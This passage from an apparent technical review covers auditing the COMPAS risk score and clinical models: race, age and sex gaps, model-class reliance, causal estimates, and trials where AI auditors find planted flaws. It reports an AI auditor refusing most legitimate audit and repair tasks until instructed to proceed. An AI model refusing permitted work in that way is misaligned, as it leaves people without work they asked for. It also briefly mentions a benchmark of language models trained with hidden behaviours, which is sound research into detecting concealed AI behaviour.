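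### What age did not explain

The researchers then subtracted the age term from each raw score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history. The predictions were poor, and the researchers give several possible reasons.

- Their records may be wrong, or they may have calculated the items differently from the sheriff's office. They had no particular reason to think so, because the ages in the same records looked reliable.
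- Their models may have had the wrong form. They consider this unlikely, because the models were flexible enough to overfit.
- Their data are incomplete, which is certain. COMPAS may depend more on survey answers than on criminal history, including answers that reflect poverty, such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage.
- Officials may calculate the score inconsistently, for example from mistyped answers.

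Some individual cases point to the last reason, typing errors. If only the two ages can lower a score, missing answers can explain a score that seems too high but not one that seems too low. Yet one person with 40 earlier charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had the lowest possible score for violence. Such errors could be common enough to matter. If 1% of entries were wrong, 23% of people would have at least one error among the 26 items for the general score.

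These results also make the close match between the two models' curves for earlier offences less reassuring. People with long records may give riskier answers to the questions missing from the file, and the mimic's curve for earlier offences would then include the effect of those answers. The two curves could therefore match even if COMPAS gave the offences themselves too little weight.

### Ages 18 and 19

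The lower edge is highest at the youngest ages, so it is not evidence that the formula is lenient towards teenagers. For the general score, the edge is 0.34 raw points higher at 18 than at 24. If 18-year-olds score no higher on average than 24-year-olds with the same visible record, the 24-year-olds must average 0.34 more points on the questions missing from the file. This is possible, because the best models of the remainder were typically wrong by about 0.5 raw points. But it would require 18-year-olds to give noticeably safer answers about work, education and drugs than 24-year-olds do.

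The edge also counts against the suggestion that COMPAS lowers the risk of all very young people to make up for missing interactions. Such an adjustment would appear as a dip in the age term, and the edge has no dip, though one could go unseen if the file has no 18-year-old with the lowest values on everything else. COMPAS may well lack interactions. When Rudin and colleagues predicted the remainder, adding age to the inputs hardly helped, and they infer that COMPAS probably ignores combinations of age and record, such as the number of crimes per year. This test is weak because the models without age still had age at first arrest, which is the same as age for people arrested for the first time.

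The fault in ProPublica's file that overrepresents re-offenders among people listed as 19 explains much of the outcome model's side of the gap. It doesn't explain the low scores, which could be partly chance. Few people can be listed as 18 or 19, because most defendants who were that age at scoring had turned 20 by April 2016. If 20 people were listed at those ages, the mimic's typical error alone would give their average score a standard error of about 0.45 points.

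Only a gap that survives correcting the ages and removing the late cases needs an explanation from inside COMPAS. (Rudin and colleagues used age on the screening date in their own models.)

### Above 70

Above age 70, the intervals of the two COMPAS curves do not overlap. That is usually strong evidence of a real gap, but it is weaker here because the file has only about 31 people in this age range. An outcome rate of 10% would mean about three re-offenders. The method used to compute the intervals may also make them too narrow.

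The lower edge runs in one straight line from age 50 upwards. This is consistent with a formula that extends a trend from younger people to ages where the recorded outcomes are erratic. It does not show that the developer simplified the formula on purpose, because a line fitted to people in their fifties and sixties would continue past 70 in the same way. The edge is also uncertain past 70, where the file has so few people that it may include nobody with the lowest value on every subscale, which would make the edge too high.

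### Race and the error without it

Rudin and colleagues also object that ProPublica's regression, which found an effect of race on the scores, assumed that the effect of age was linear. The median age at scoring was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so the race term could pick up age effects that the linear term missed. This criticism does not apply to the GAMs in the later audit, which could fit nonlinear age effects.

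They also tested race directly by predicting the remainder of the general score with and without race as an input. The table adds two figures calculated from their prediction errors.

| Method | Error without race | Error with race | Extra squared error without race | Smallest matching race difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | 0.572 | 0.562 | 3.6% | 0.21 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 3.5% | 0.20 |
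| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 | 5.6% | 0.24 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 | 3.1% | 0.18 |

Rudin and colleagues see little difference between the two columns of errors and hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

The last column shows that race can matter more than a small change in error suggests. Suppose two racial groups with the same other inputs differ by d raw points. Leaving out race then raises the squared error by d² times the variance of group membership that the other inputs cannot predict. That variance is at most 1/4, so d is at least twice the square root of the increase. For boosted trees, the error rises from 0.506 to 0.520 and the squared error from 0.256 to 0.270, so d is at least 0.24 raw points. Under age 33, being four years younger has about the same effect on the score.

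Including race reduced the error for all four methods, and did so again for the violence score. The eight comparisons use largely the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be. Without margins of error, some of the improvement could also be noise.

Near-equal errors would not rule out proxies for race either. In the extreme case where a score depended only on race and another column in the file matched race perfectly, models with and without race would have identical errors. Conversely, adding race may lower the error simply because race helps predict the 22 missing answers, even though the documented formula does not include race.

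### Models that fit equally well

Rudin and colleagues remark that for each accurate model of COMPAS that used race, they could find one almost as accurate without using race. An auditor who examines only one of many models that fit about equally well may report a feature that the others lack. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) therefore study all the good models at once. They choose a class of models and a reference model, then collect every model in the class whose average loss is at most ε above the reference model's. They call these models a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

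For each model in the set, they measure how much it relies on an input:

reliance = loss after scrambling the input / loss before

Scrambling means giving each person the input value of another person picked at random. A ratio of 1 means the model does not need the input, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling the input doubles the model's loss. The lowest and highest ratios in the set form a range called model class reliance.

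Fisher and colleagues applied this to the violence scores of 3,373 black and white defendants in Broward County. They built a flexible class of regression models from 500 of the defendants and allowed a loss up to about 10% above the reference model's.

| Inputs scrambled together | Reference model | Range over good models | 95% interval for the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
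| Age, earlier offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

A good model of the COMPAS scores can leave out race and sex, but every good model needs at least one of age, earlier offences and the type of charge. The researchers conclude that race and sex play between no role and a modest one in the scores.

A "modest" reliance can correspond to a wide range of differences between groups. In an additive model where race accounts for all of the reliance, the two groups are of equal size, and errors are unrelated to race, a reliance of 1.09 means that the groups differ by 0.42 typical errors, and 1.56 means a difference of 1.06. If the typical error were 2 points on the 1–10 scale, as it is for the general score, the range would run from no difference to about two points.

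To apply the range to COMPAS, Fisher and colleagues have to assume that at least one good model in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured proxies for them. An auditor without the questionnaire cannot check that assumption. If COMPAS depends heavily on a question about jobs that is loosely related to race, scrambling race in a model that never saw the question would reveal little of that dependence.

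Laberge and colleagues asked a narrower question about two men whom ProPublica had compared. One, a black 22-year-old charged with a misdemeanour and with no earlier offences, got a COMPAS score of 6. The other, a white 54-year-old charged with a felony and with three earlier offences, got a 3. The researchers' models predicted 4.9 and 2.5. To divide the difference between the predictions among the inputs, they moved from the older man's values to the younger man's in small steps and added up how much each input changed the prediction.

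In the best-fitting model, age and race both raised the younger man's score, while his lighter charge and clean record lowered it. The researchers then examined every model whose loss, including a penalty for complexity, was within 2% of the minimum. Some of these models gave race a negative effect, but in all of them age had a positive effect, and it was the largest effect. Race is therefore a possible explanation of the difference between the two men's scores, but not a necessary one given the seven visible inputs. The researchers call this a proof of concept because COMPAS uses far more than seven inputs.

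The result of this kind of argument can depend on the tolerance. In the experiment on the remainder, leaving out race raised the squared error by 3.1% to 5.6%, so a model without race would count as good at a tolerance of 10% but not at 2%. This comparison is only rough because the studies used different scores and measures of loss. An auditor should report how the answer changes with the tolerance.

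### Causal estimates

Two recent papers analyse the Broward data with causal methods. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, calculate ranges for effects that the data cannot determine exactly. They use an algorithm and their own background knowledge to draw a diagram of which variables may cause which. Then they sample thousands of possible versions of the hidden causes that fit the diagram and the data, and report the interval that contains 95% of the resulting effects.

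They split the effect of race on the chance of a score above 5 into three parts. The direct effect runs straight from race to the score. The indirect effect runs through something race influences, such as a criminal record. The spurious effect comes from causes that race and the score share. For black defendants compared with everyone else, the direct and indirect effects are zero and the spurious effect is between 23 and 28 percentage points.

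The two zeros come from the diagram, which has no path of arrows from race to the score. Once they are fixed, the spurious effect must equal the whole difference between the groups, 25.4 points in the data. The interval therefore estimates the raw difference, without adjusting for age or criminal record, and does not show how that difference arises. Rho and colleagues warn that another algorithm could produce a slightly different diagram, and a diagram with an arrow from race to criminal record would divide the 25.4 points differently.

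For age, their table gives a direct effect of between 3 and 45 points, so people over 30 would be more likely to get a high score if they were under 30. This agrees with the falling edge but cannot help explain the gap at 18 and 19, because the analysis puts everyone under 30 in one group. For sex, the intervals for the indirect and spurious effects both include zero.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, compare black defendants' scores with those of other defendants who have similar measured characteristics. One method gives more weight to people who are under-represented in their group, another matches similar people and discards the rest, and a third uses a causal forest, which splits the data into groups of similar people and compares scores within each. Depending on the method, scores were 12% to 19% higher for black defendants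 and 5% to 9% higher for Hispanic defendants.

The paper concludes that race causes higher scores. But all three methods adjust only for measured variables, and the public file lacks the answers on work, education and drugs. If black and white defendants with the same record answer those questions differently, the estimates include the effect of those differences on the scores. The estimates are good evidence that scores differ by race among people with similar records, as the mimic model also found, but much weaker evidence about how the formula produces the difference.

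Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that AI models amplify the bias in the data. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions of a logistic regression trained on those scores. The researchers built the regression themselves, so this finding is about imitating COMPAS, not about COMPAS itself. Turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions can produce such an increase by itself. If 60% of one group and 40% of another had high scores, a model whose only input was group membership would be most accurate if it predicted "high" for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

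These estimates measure different things, so they are easier to reconcile than they look. The 25 points are a raw difference in high scores, the 12% to 19% is a difference between people with similar records, and the reliance figures measure how much a model's accuracy depends on race and sex.

None of them compares the scores with what people went on to do, but the race gap depends on that comparison. For the gap to appear, black defendants' scores must be higher, relative to white defendants' scores, than their recorded outcomes justify. Missing answers could cause this if they are related to race and COMPAS gives them more weight than their link with re-arrest justifies. Missed offences could also cause it, but only if the police miss a larger share of black re-offenders than of white ones. Arrest data for violent crime in other states show this pattern, while drug arrests suggest the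 reverse. The size of the gap may also depend on the fitting algorithm, since different GAMs fitted to the same outcomes gave different estimates for race.

### Sex

A shortage of records is a poor explanation of the sex gap, because the file has 1,175 women. A simpler possible explanation is that the documented formula has no term for sex. Rho and colleagues cite earlier work showing that women re-offend less often than men with similar criminal histories. A score that ignored sex would then be too high for women and too low for men, which is the direction of the gap.

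But this explains only part of the gap. If COMPAS did not use sex and nothing else differed, the mimic's effect for sex would be zero. Instead, the mimic predicts higher scores for women than for men with the same visible inputs, so something must raise women's scores. Women may give riskier answers to the missing questions, perhaps about finding well-paid work. Or the company may have compared women only with other women when it converted raw scores to the 1–10 scale, which could give a woman a higher final score than a man with the same raw score.

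An auditor can test the second idea now, because ProPublica's data include the raw scores. If a mimic trained on raw scores no longer rates women as riskier, the conversion is the likely cause. If it still does, the missing answers become a more likely cause. The outcome records could also contribute, if the police catch a smaller share of the women who re-offend than of the men who do.

| Gap | Explanations weakened | Explanations still standing | Record that would decide |
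| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ages 18 and 19 | A formula that is lenient towards teenagers, including to make up for missing interactions | Wrong ages and missing non-offenders in the file; very few people; safer answers to missing questions | Ages on the day of scoring, with late cases removed; then subscale values for the youngest people |
| Above 70 | A special rule for the very old | Too few people; a simple trend continued past the data, by choice or not | Outcomes for several hundred more people over 70; the developer's fitting notes |
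| Race | Too few records; a straight-line age term; race as an explicit input | Missing answers related to race and weighted too heavily; missed offences; choice of GAM | The 22 missing answers for each person; arrest rates by race and type of offence in Broward County |
| Sex | Too few records; omission of sex as the whole cause | Omission of sex combined with missing answers or with the conversion to the 1–10 scale; missed offences | Raw scores and the conversion tables; the missing answers for women and men |

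## How well auditors find causes that are known in advance

Nobody outside the company can check whether an explanation of the COMPAS gaps is correct, because the formula is secret. A known-answer test avoids this problem by having researchers plant a hidden flaw in a model and ask an auditor to find it. Stop-and-Frisk and Chicago came close to this, since part of each model's structure was public, but neither had a planted flaw. The test should also include clean models, because otherwise an auditor who reports a flaw in every model would score perfectly. The researchers should write down what counts as a correct answer before they see any reports, since it is easy to accept a vague one afterwards.

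### Twenty-four flaws in stroke models

For a test of this kind, Liu and Yang built the clinical models whose surrogates were described earlier. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries and recorded 25 usable inputs for each, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness. They trained models on the patients who joined up to March 1995 and kept the 7,686 who joined later for testing. For each of two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months, they trained a logistic regression, a boosted GAM, boosted trees and a neural network. They also made three flawed copies of each of these eight clean models, for a total of 32 models.

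A flaw was a function δ added to the model's log-odds f:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

- For an under-predicted subgroup, δ was −1 for patients who met two or three conditions, such as women who had lost half of their visual field. This turns a risk of 50% into 27%.
- For a reversed risk factor, δ was −2(f(x) − f(x_ref)), where x_ref is the same patient with that factor at its reference value. If drowsiness added 0.9 to the log-odds, the flaw subtracted 1.8, so drowsiness now lowered them by 0.9.
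- For an implausible step, δ was +1 or −1 above a cut point, such as an age of 69.

The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could query the models but had no access to patient records, outcomes or the models' code. It was asked to look for problems of these three kinds but was not told that flaws had been planted. It audited each model three times.

The tool's error messages originally showed part of the code that added the flaw, which could have broken the blinding. Liu and Yang noticed this in a review before the first run and fixed it. They also saved all 1,219 tool calls from these audits, and none was an attempt to look inside the tool.

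### What Astra found

Astra's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for surrogates that an analyst fitted. Some of that advantage probably comes from their larger size, because Astra's had a median of 128 terms and the analyst's had a median of 42.

It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). A run counted as a success if the reported subgroup and the true one shared at least half of their combined members and the reported shift was −0.5 or lower. All three misses were on one model, where the flaw reversed the smallest effect, 0.29 in log-odds. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 models, and the 95% interval is 80% to 99%. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 flaws, but they knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors.

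Astra also reported many other problems. A program checked 1,089 of its reports against the models' average behaviour, mostly with a threshold of 0.25 in log-odds, and 60% failed.

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: present on average, but below 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: present only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

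Most of the failures were therefore real but small. (Liu and Yang chose the three classes of failure after seeing the results.)

Astra's results on the clean models are more worrying. It listed an average of 17 problems per run, compared with 10 on the flawed models, and gave an empty list in only 3 of the 24 clean runs. The order of the list helps when a model has a serious flaw, since Astra put the planted flaw first in 68 of the 72 runs. On clean models, the first problem listed passed the check in 6 runs and did not exist in 11.

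Suppose one model in ten has a flaw like these. Among 100 models, the serious flaw would be first on the list for about 9, but about 79 clean models would also have a first item. Checking each first item with further queries would cut the 79 to about 23, which is still more than two clean models for every flawed one. However, the items that survive the check are real features of the models.

### Finding a departure without explaining it

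Liu and Yang added the stroke flaws to finished models, so nothing in the data or training had caused them. In a real model, unrecorded deaths, a shortage of training data or a missing interaction could each produce the same shift, and an auditor could not tell them apart by querying the model, as in the invented Worlds A, B and C. The judging program could therefore score a flaw's location and size, but not its cause.

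Astra also listed relationships that it found surprising, and Liu and Yang tested whether these held among patients who had joined the trial later. Of 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, 11% held, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. A regression scan of the training data produced a shorter list of its strongest candidates, and 28% of those held. After Liu and Yang removed the relationships that failed the same test in the training data, the rates were 33% for Astra and 30% for the scan. A faithful surrogate also copies the model's noise. An auditor who has real outcomes can at least compare the surrogate with them, which Astra could not do.

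Some trials plant a known cause in the training data. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and removed many of the recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, as if families had taken dying relatives home. A neural network trained on these records put the group's log-odds of death 1.60 too low. When Astra could run calculations, it located the group in all six runs. It also raised one false alarm in six runs on a network trained on correct records. But the task required only the group and the size of the shift, so Astra's score did not depend on whether it suspected missing deaths.

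Without the calculator and with only a one-sentence system instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks. One of its arguments was that nobody can identify a distortion without a reference to measure it against, which is mathematically correct. Liu and Yang then told it to choose the most defensible reference and continue, and it declined none of 24. An auditor who gives a similar instruction should report which reference the model chose, because the finding depends on it.

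The simulated data also showed that a false pattern can pass a common check, which is whether it recurs across resamples. Three networks trained on resamples of the same patients all showed an interaction between two laboratory values (−0.55, −0.57 and −0.85), although Liu and Yang had not put one into the data. Bootstrap intervals for a gap have the same limit, because a false pattern that appears in every resample will look stable.

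In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) did not tell the auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, what kind of flaw to look for. Their small networks decided whether a radiotherapy request needed a physicist, according to four written rules. In some training sets, one rule applied only when another did too, so the network learned to ignore it. Claude had the rules and the network's weights but could not run code. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. Simple statistics, chosen with knowledge of the flaws, found the broken rule in 15 of the 18.

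Claude had more trouble with the five healthy networks. It cleared two without prompting and a third only tentatively, after running out of time. It raised a false alarm on the fourth and reached no verdict on the fifth. It also missed an unplanted flaw in four pilot networks, which wrongly approved about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing anatomical structure. Claude reported only the planted flaw. So a high score on planted flaws does not show that an auditor's list is complete. Claude could also compare the network with written rules, which a COMPAS auditor does not have.

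### A diagnosis that has to name the cause

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) scored whether the cause itself was identified correctly. The study simulated 16 diseases, with three cohorts per disease and 12,000 patients per cohort, and injected one of two causes of unequal errors between groups.

In the model-driven setting, the researchers held the outcomes fixed and inflated the values in some clinical columns for the disadvantaged group. The model relied on those columns, so it overestimated the group's risk. In the label-noise setting, they flipped about 40% of the recorded outcomes for uninsured patients, against about 4% in the control.

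The diagnosis compares two measurements. One replaces the suspect columns with values from a reference group and records how far the predictions move. The other takes the average distance between predictions and recorded outcomes in the group, minus the same average for everyone else. Both are judged against a control cohort with the same disease but no injected cause. The measurement that rises more above its control decides the label, and if neither rises much the label is "no material disparity". These are the averages for diabetes:

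| Injected cause | Movement of predictions | Extra distance from outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (control) | 0.282 | 0.104 |
| Model-driven | 0.398 | 0.112 |
| Label noise | 0.262 | 0.187 |

The diagnosis was right in all 144 cases (16 diseases, three cohorts and three settings), but the conditions were about as favourable as possible. Only one cause was active at a time, the program was given the columns to replace, and it had a matched control. Auditors of the Broward County data have no such control, because no version of that data exists without the disparity.

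### When the all-clear is false

Roy and colleagues then violated two of those conditions. When they injected both causes together, the diagnosis returned "model-driven" in 21 of 48 runs and "label noise" in the other 27. Each label named only one of the two causes, so a reader would wrongly conclude that about half of the cohorts had a problem only with the model and the rest only with the records.

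When the disparity was model-driven but the program replaced unrelated columns, it got none of 48 runs right. It returned "no material disparity" in 36 and blamed label noise in the other 12. The 36 false all-clears carry the same label as true ones, and the 12 would send an investigator to the wrong place. (There is a hint in the underlying numbers, because the predictions moved far less than in the control, probably because the control still used the right columns. An auditor with a wrong list would use it for both.)

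An audit can also miss a real difference when a group is small. The largest difference in error rates between age groups averaged 0.11 and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had so few positive cases that the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.33 or more. Roy and colleagues recommend publishing the list of replaced columns and the smallest detectable difference next to every verdict, and reading the label as a ranking of candidates.

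The measurement for label noise has a further weakness for auditing arrest data, because random flips and missed offences move it in opposite directions. Suppose a group's true re-offending rate is 30% and the model predicts the recorded rate r for everyone in the group. The average distance between prediction and record is then 2r(1 − r), or 0.42 with perfect records. Flipping 40% of the records at random raises the recorded rate to 46% and the distance to 0.50. If the police instead miss a quarter of re-offenders, the recorded rate falls to 22.5% and the distance to 0.35. Auditors who look for a rise in the distance would therefore probably overlook the missed arrests. They could also mistake a missing input for label noise, since it makes outcomes harder to predict and increases the distance even when every record is correct.

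### Causes that other trials plant

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, removed members of a disadvantaged group from training data, flipped some of the group's good outcomes to bad, or added a column that revealed group membership. They used a separate measure for each problem, and in nearly every dataset each measure responded mainly to the problem it was meant to detect. The exception was COMPAS, where the measure of label bias barely rose. All three measures require the developer's training data.

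Their experiments also indicate which causes matter most. Removing all black defendants from the COMPAS training data only reduced the racial gap in how often a model recognised people who did not re-offend from 0.17 to 0.16. In census data on income, relabelling 20% of high-income women as low-income raised the gap between men and women from 0.08 to 0.21. A shortage of records is therefore a weaker explanation for a difference between large groups. These results are little evidence about 18-year-olds, because a model can learn the general effect of earlier offences from other people but not what happens at 18.

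*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that leaving out a feature generally created no disparity between groups unless another bias was present. This fits the earlier result that a correct score leaves no gap on the probability scale, though the two results are about different quantities.

In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, SHIFT detected a planted change in the mix of people 94% of the time, but it identified the affected subgroup with only 42% accuracy. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) uses GAMs and other tools to identify the inputs whose relationship with the outcome has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) simulates faults in real datasets but does not cover changes in how outcomes are defined or observed, which it leaves to future work.

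| Explanation of a gap | Who planted it | What they scored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too few records | Ceccon and colleagues | Response of a measure of group size |
| Changed population | Singh and colleagues | Detection, subgroup and inputs |
| Faulty outcome records | Roy and colleagues | The cause, from a fixed list |
| Missing input | *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* | Effect on groups, not diagnosis |
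| Formula of the wrong form | None of these trials | – |
| Deliberate simplicity | None of these trials | – |

### What a fuller trial would need

Researchers do not seem to have published a trial in which they plant all the rival explanations of a gap and ask an auditor to choose between them. The existing trials are also easier than a real audit. The stroke flaws were large and their kinds were announced in advance, and Astra could query the models freely, whereas a COMPAS auditor has a fixed file. The way researchers plant a flaw also affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 language models hidden behaviours and found the behaviours easier to detect when the training had used synthetic documents than when it had used demonstrations.

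A fuller trial should score the auditor's evidence as well as the answer. *DataTrace* (2026), a test in which language models trace faults in data systems, found that an average of 18% of correct answers lacked the supporting evidence. An auditor choosing from a short list of causes can also be right by luck. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) scores the type of a fault separately from its location, and the language models it tested had low accuracy on both.

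Even the best auditor will be unable to identify some causes. Suppose a trial used the four invented worlds with three age bands equally often. An auditor could identify World D from the individual records but could only guess between A, B and C. The best possible accuracy would be 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3, or 50%. A fair marking scheme would accept "A, B or C" as a complete answer in those three worlds and mark down anyone who named just one.

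Auditors can also run a small known-answer test on their own file. A colleague replaces the COMPAS scores with scores from an invented formula, adding random errors of about 2 points so that the invented scores are as hard to copy as the real ones. In some versions, the colleague also subtracts a point from the score of everyone under 21. The auditor then runs the whole comparison without knowing which version they have.

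## Ranking the explanations and choosing the next test

An auditor can rarely run every test on every gap. Some tests take an afternoon with the file, and others depend on a company's cooperation. Auditors therefore benefit from a standard order for the tests and a way to update the ranking of the explanations as results come in.

### A working order

The order below puts cheap tests first. It also puts a test early if the fault it looks for would spoil the later ones.

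1. Check the audit itself. The auditor refits both models with other algorithms, corrects the intervals for the number of values examined, and compares results with and without rescaling. This costs only computing time, and a gap that disappears needs no other explanation.
2. Check the outcome records, starting with a plot of the outcome rate against every date and code. Every test that uses the outcome model depends on these records.
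3. Compare the scores of people with identical visible inputs. This needs no model, and the result affects how to interpret the mimic's errors later.
4. Test for omitted inputs with signed errors or swapped predictions.
5. Test the form of the score by fitting mimics of rising complexity to the scores, then the same series to the outcomes. A hidden input can stop the mimic's error from falling, so the auditor should look for one first.
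6. Ask the developer whatever the file cannot answer.

The COMPAS audits show why auditors should check the outcome records before they test for omitted inputs. Tan and colleagues published their test for missing inputs in 2018, a year before Barenstein reported the extra re-offenders in ProPublica's data. The test uses the outcome model's errors, so its result depends on a file that seems to contain those extra re-offenders.

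The order is only a default. Steps 4 and 5 overlap, because the signed-error test needs accurate models and the auditor may have to fit a random forest to get them. If a developer is likely to take months to reply, the auditor should send a first request at the start and narrow it later.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what an auditor should expect under each explanation. An equals sign marks a prediction that at least one other explanation shares. "Any" means the explanation is compatible with every pattern in that column.

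| Explanation | Interval for the gap | Scores at identical inputs | Mimic's error as its form grows more complex | Signed errors of the two models | New data that would change the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor's models too rigid | = Narrow | = Same | = Falls late | = Related | = None |
| Too few audit records | Wide | = Same | = Any | = Unrelated | More records of the same kind |
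| Wrong outcome records | = Narrow | = Same | = Any | = Unrelated | Outcomes from another source |
| Changed population | = Narrow | = Same | = Any | = Unrelated | Records from the original population |
| Too few training records | = Narrow | = Same | = Any | = Unrelated | Scores from a model retrained on more people |
| Hidden input that predicts the outcome | = Narrow | = Different | = Levels off above zero | = Related | = The missing column |
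| Hidden input that does not | = Narrow | = Different | = Levels off above zero | = Unrelated | = The missing column |
| Formula too complex | = Narrow | = Same | = Falls late | = Unrelated | = None |
| Formula too simple by accident | = Narrow | = Same | = Falls to zero early | = Unrelated | = None |
| Formula simple on purpose | = Narrow | = Same | = Falls to zero early | = Unrelated | = None |

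These predictions assume a single cause, scores without clerical errors and, except in the second row, a large audit file. Real files do not always meet these assumptions. For example, wrong outcome records can produce related errors if the police watch people with high scores more closely.

Only five of the fifty cells are unmarked, and four of those are in the last column, which takes the most resources to fill in. Wrong outcome records, a changed population and a shortage of training records share their first four predictions, so the auditor needs a new kind of data to tell them apart. The last two rows are identical, so only the developer can settle which explanation applies.

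An auditor can still narrow the list by combining two findings that each fit more than one explanation. Different scores at identical inputs suggest a hidden input, which may or may not predict the outcome. If the surrogate and outcome models' signed errors are also related, that suggests the hidden input does predict the outcome.

### Updating the odds on the four worlds

Bayes' rule turns such predictions into a ranking. The auditor gives each explanation E a prior probability, multiplies it by the likelihood (the probability of the new evidence D if that explanation is true), and rescales the results to add up to 1:

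P(Eᵢ | D) = P(Eᵢ) P(D | Eᵢ) / Σⱼ P(Eⱼ) P(D | Eⱼ)

In the four invented worlds, the explanations are thin training data (World A), steps chosen by the developer (B), a fitted straight line (C) and a hidden input (D). Suppose the auditor starts with the priors in the first row of the table, then finds that everyone in the same age band has the same score. Later, the developer proves that it had plenty of training data.

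| | Thin data | Straight line | Chosen steps | Hidden input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Likelihood of identical scores | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.008 |
| Probability after the row check | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood of ample training data | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability after the training records | 0.001 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

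The row check moves the hidden input from first place to last. Its likelihood is 0.02 instead of zero because everyone in an age band might give the same answer to a hidden question. The other three explanations become more probable but keep their ratio of 3:2:1, because identical scores are equally likely under each of them, so the check doesn't help the auditor choose among those three.

The training records almost rule out thin data as an explanation, so most of its probability shifts to the remaining explanations. The straight line and the chosen steps keep their starting ratio of 2:1, and the hidden input rises from 0.013 to 0.026.

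Auditors can use the same numbers to choose the next test. After the row check, asking for the number of training records is a good choice because it splits the remaining probability almost in half, 0.49 to 0.51. Asking whether the developer chose the steps splits it 0.16 to 0.84, so the likely answer would rule out much less. More queries would barely split it. The fitting code could separate all the explanations but is probably the hardest to obtain. A test is also less useful if every answer would lead to the same remedy.

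The auditor should not count the same evidence twice. Here, a mimic error of zero and identical scores within each age band are the same fact, so multiplying by 0.02 for each would reduce the hidden input's weight by a factor of 2,500 when the evidence supports only a factor of 50.

The even spacing of the scores (0.55, 0.40 and 0.25) is also evidence against thin data. Three samples of 20 people from these populations would produce evenly spaced rates only about 4% of the time. If the auditor sets the likelihood of even spacing at 0.04 under thin data and 1 under the other explanations, the probability of thin data falls from 0.49 to about 0.04. That drop is probably too large, because the auditor noticed the pattern only after seeing the scores and might have found several other patterns just as striking. The spacing also doesn't help the auditor distinguish a fitted line from chosen steps.

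### Are the priors arbitrary?

The priors in this example, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.40, are made up. In a real audit, they can come from facts that the auditor knew before running the tests. The auditors of COMPAS had only a small part of its questionnaire, so a high prior for a hidden input is easy to defend. For the Stop-and-Frisk score, which has a published formula, that prior should be close to zero. Auditors can also look at the developer's earlier models, since a company that has always fitted straight lines may well have done so again. But auditors know of few past gaps with confirmed causes, so much of any prior will be judgement.

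A hidden input would need a prior of 98% to remain as likely as the other explanations combined after the row check, so auditors who disagree widely about priors would still agree that it is now unlikely. Their ranking of the other three explanations, however, comes entirely from their priors. An auditor who began with 0.25 for each explanation would assign 0.33 to each of those three after the row check, and 0.49 each to the line and the chosen steps after seeing the training records.

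The likelihoods are partly judgement too. If the auditor gave identical scores a 20% chance under a hidden input, instead of 2%, the probability of a hidden input after the row check would be 0.12. Auditors could get better figures from known-answer tests by recording how often each planted cause produces each result. Until then, an auditor should publish the priors and the likelihoods separately, so that readers can substitute their own.

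A more serious problem is that the true cause may not be on the list. The probabilities add up to 1 because the auditor considered only four explanations. Suppose the auditor reserves 0.10 for "something else", reduces the other priors by a tenth, and assumes that an unlisted cause fits both pieces of evidence perfectly. After both updates, the straight line has a probability of 0.48, the chosen steps 0.24 and "something else" 0.26. The probability of "something else" has more than doubled only because the evidence counted against listed explanations. An auditor who sees this should look for new explanations before ordering another test.

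The causes can also act together, as in PATTERN, where the developers chose how to number the age bands and then fitted a straight line to the numbers. Four causes can combine in 15 ways, and few auditors could give a sensible prior for each combination, so it is more practical to ask separately whether each cause contributes to the gap. Identical scores within each age band rule out a hidden input that varies within a band, whether alone or in combination with other causes. But evidence for a fitted line does not rule out a deliberate choice, because the developer may have chosen the line for its simplicity.

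### What more access adds

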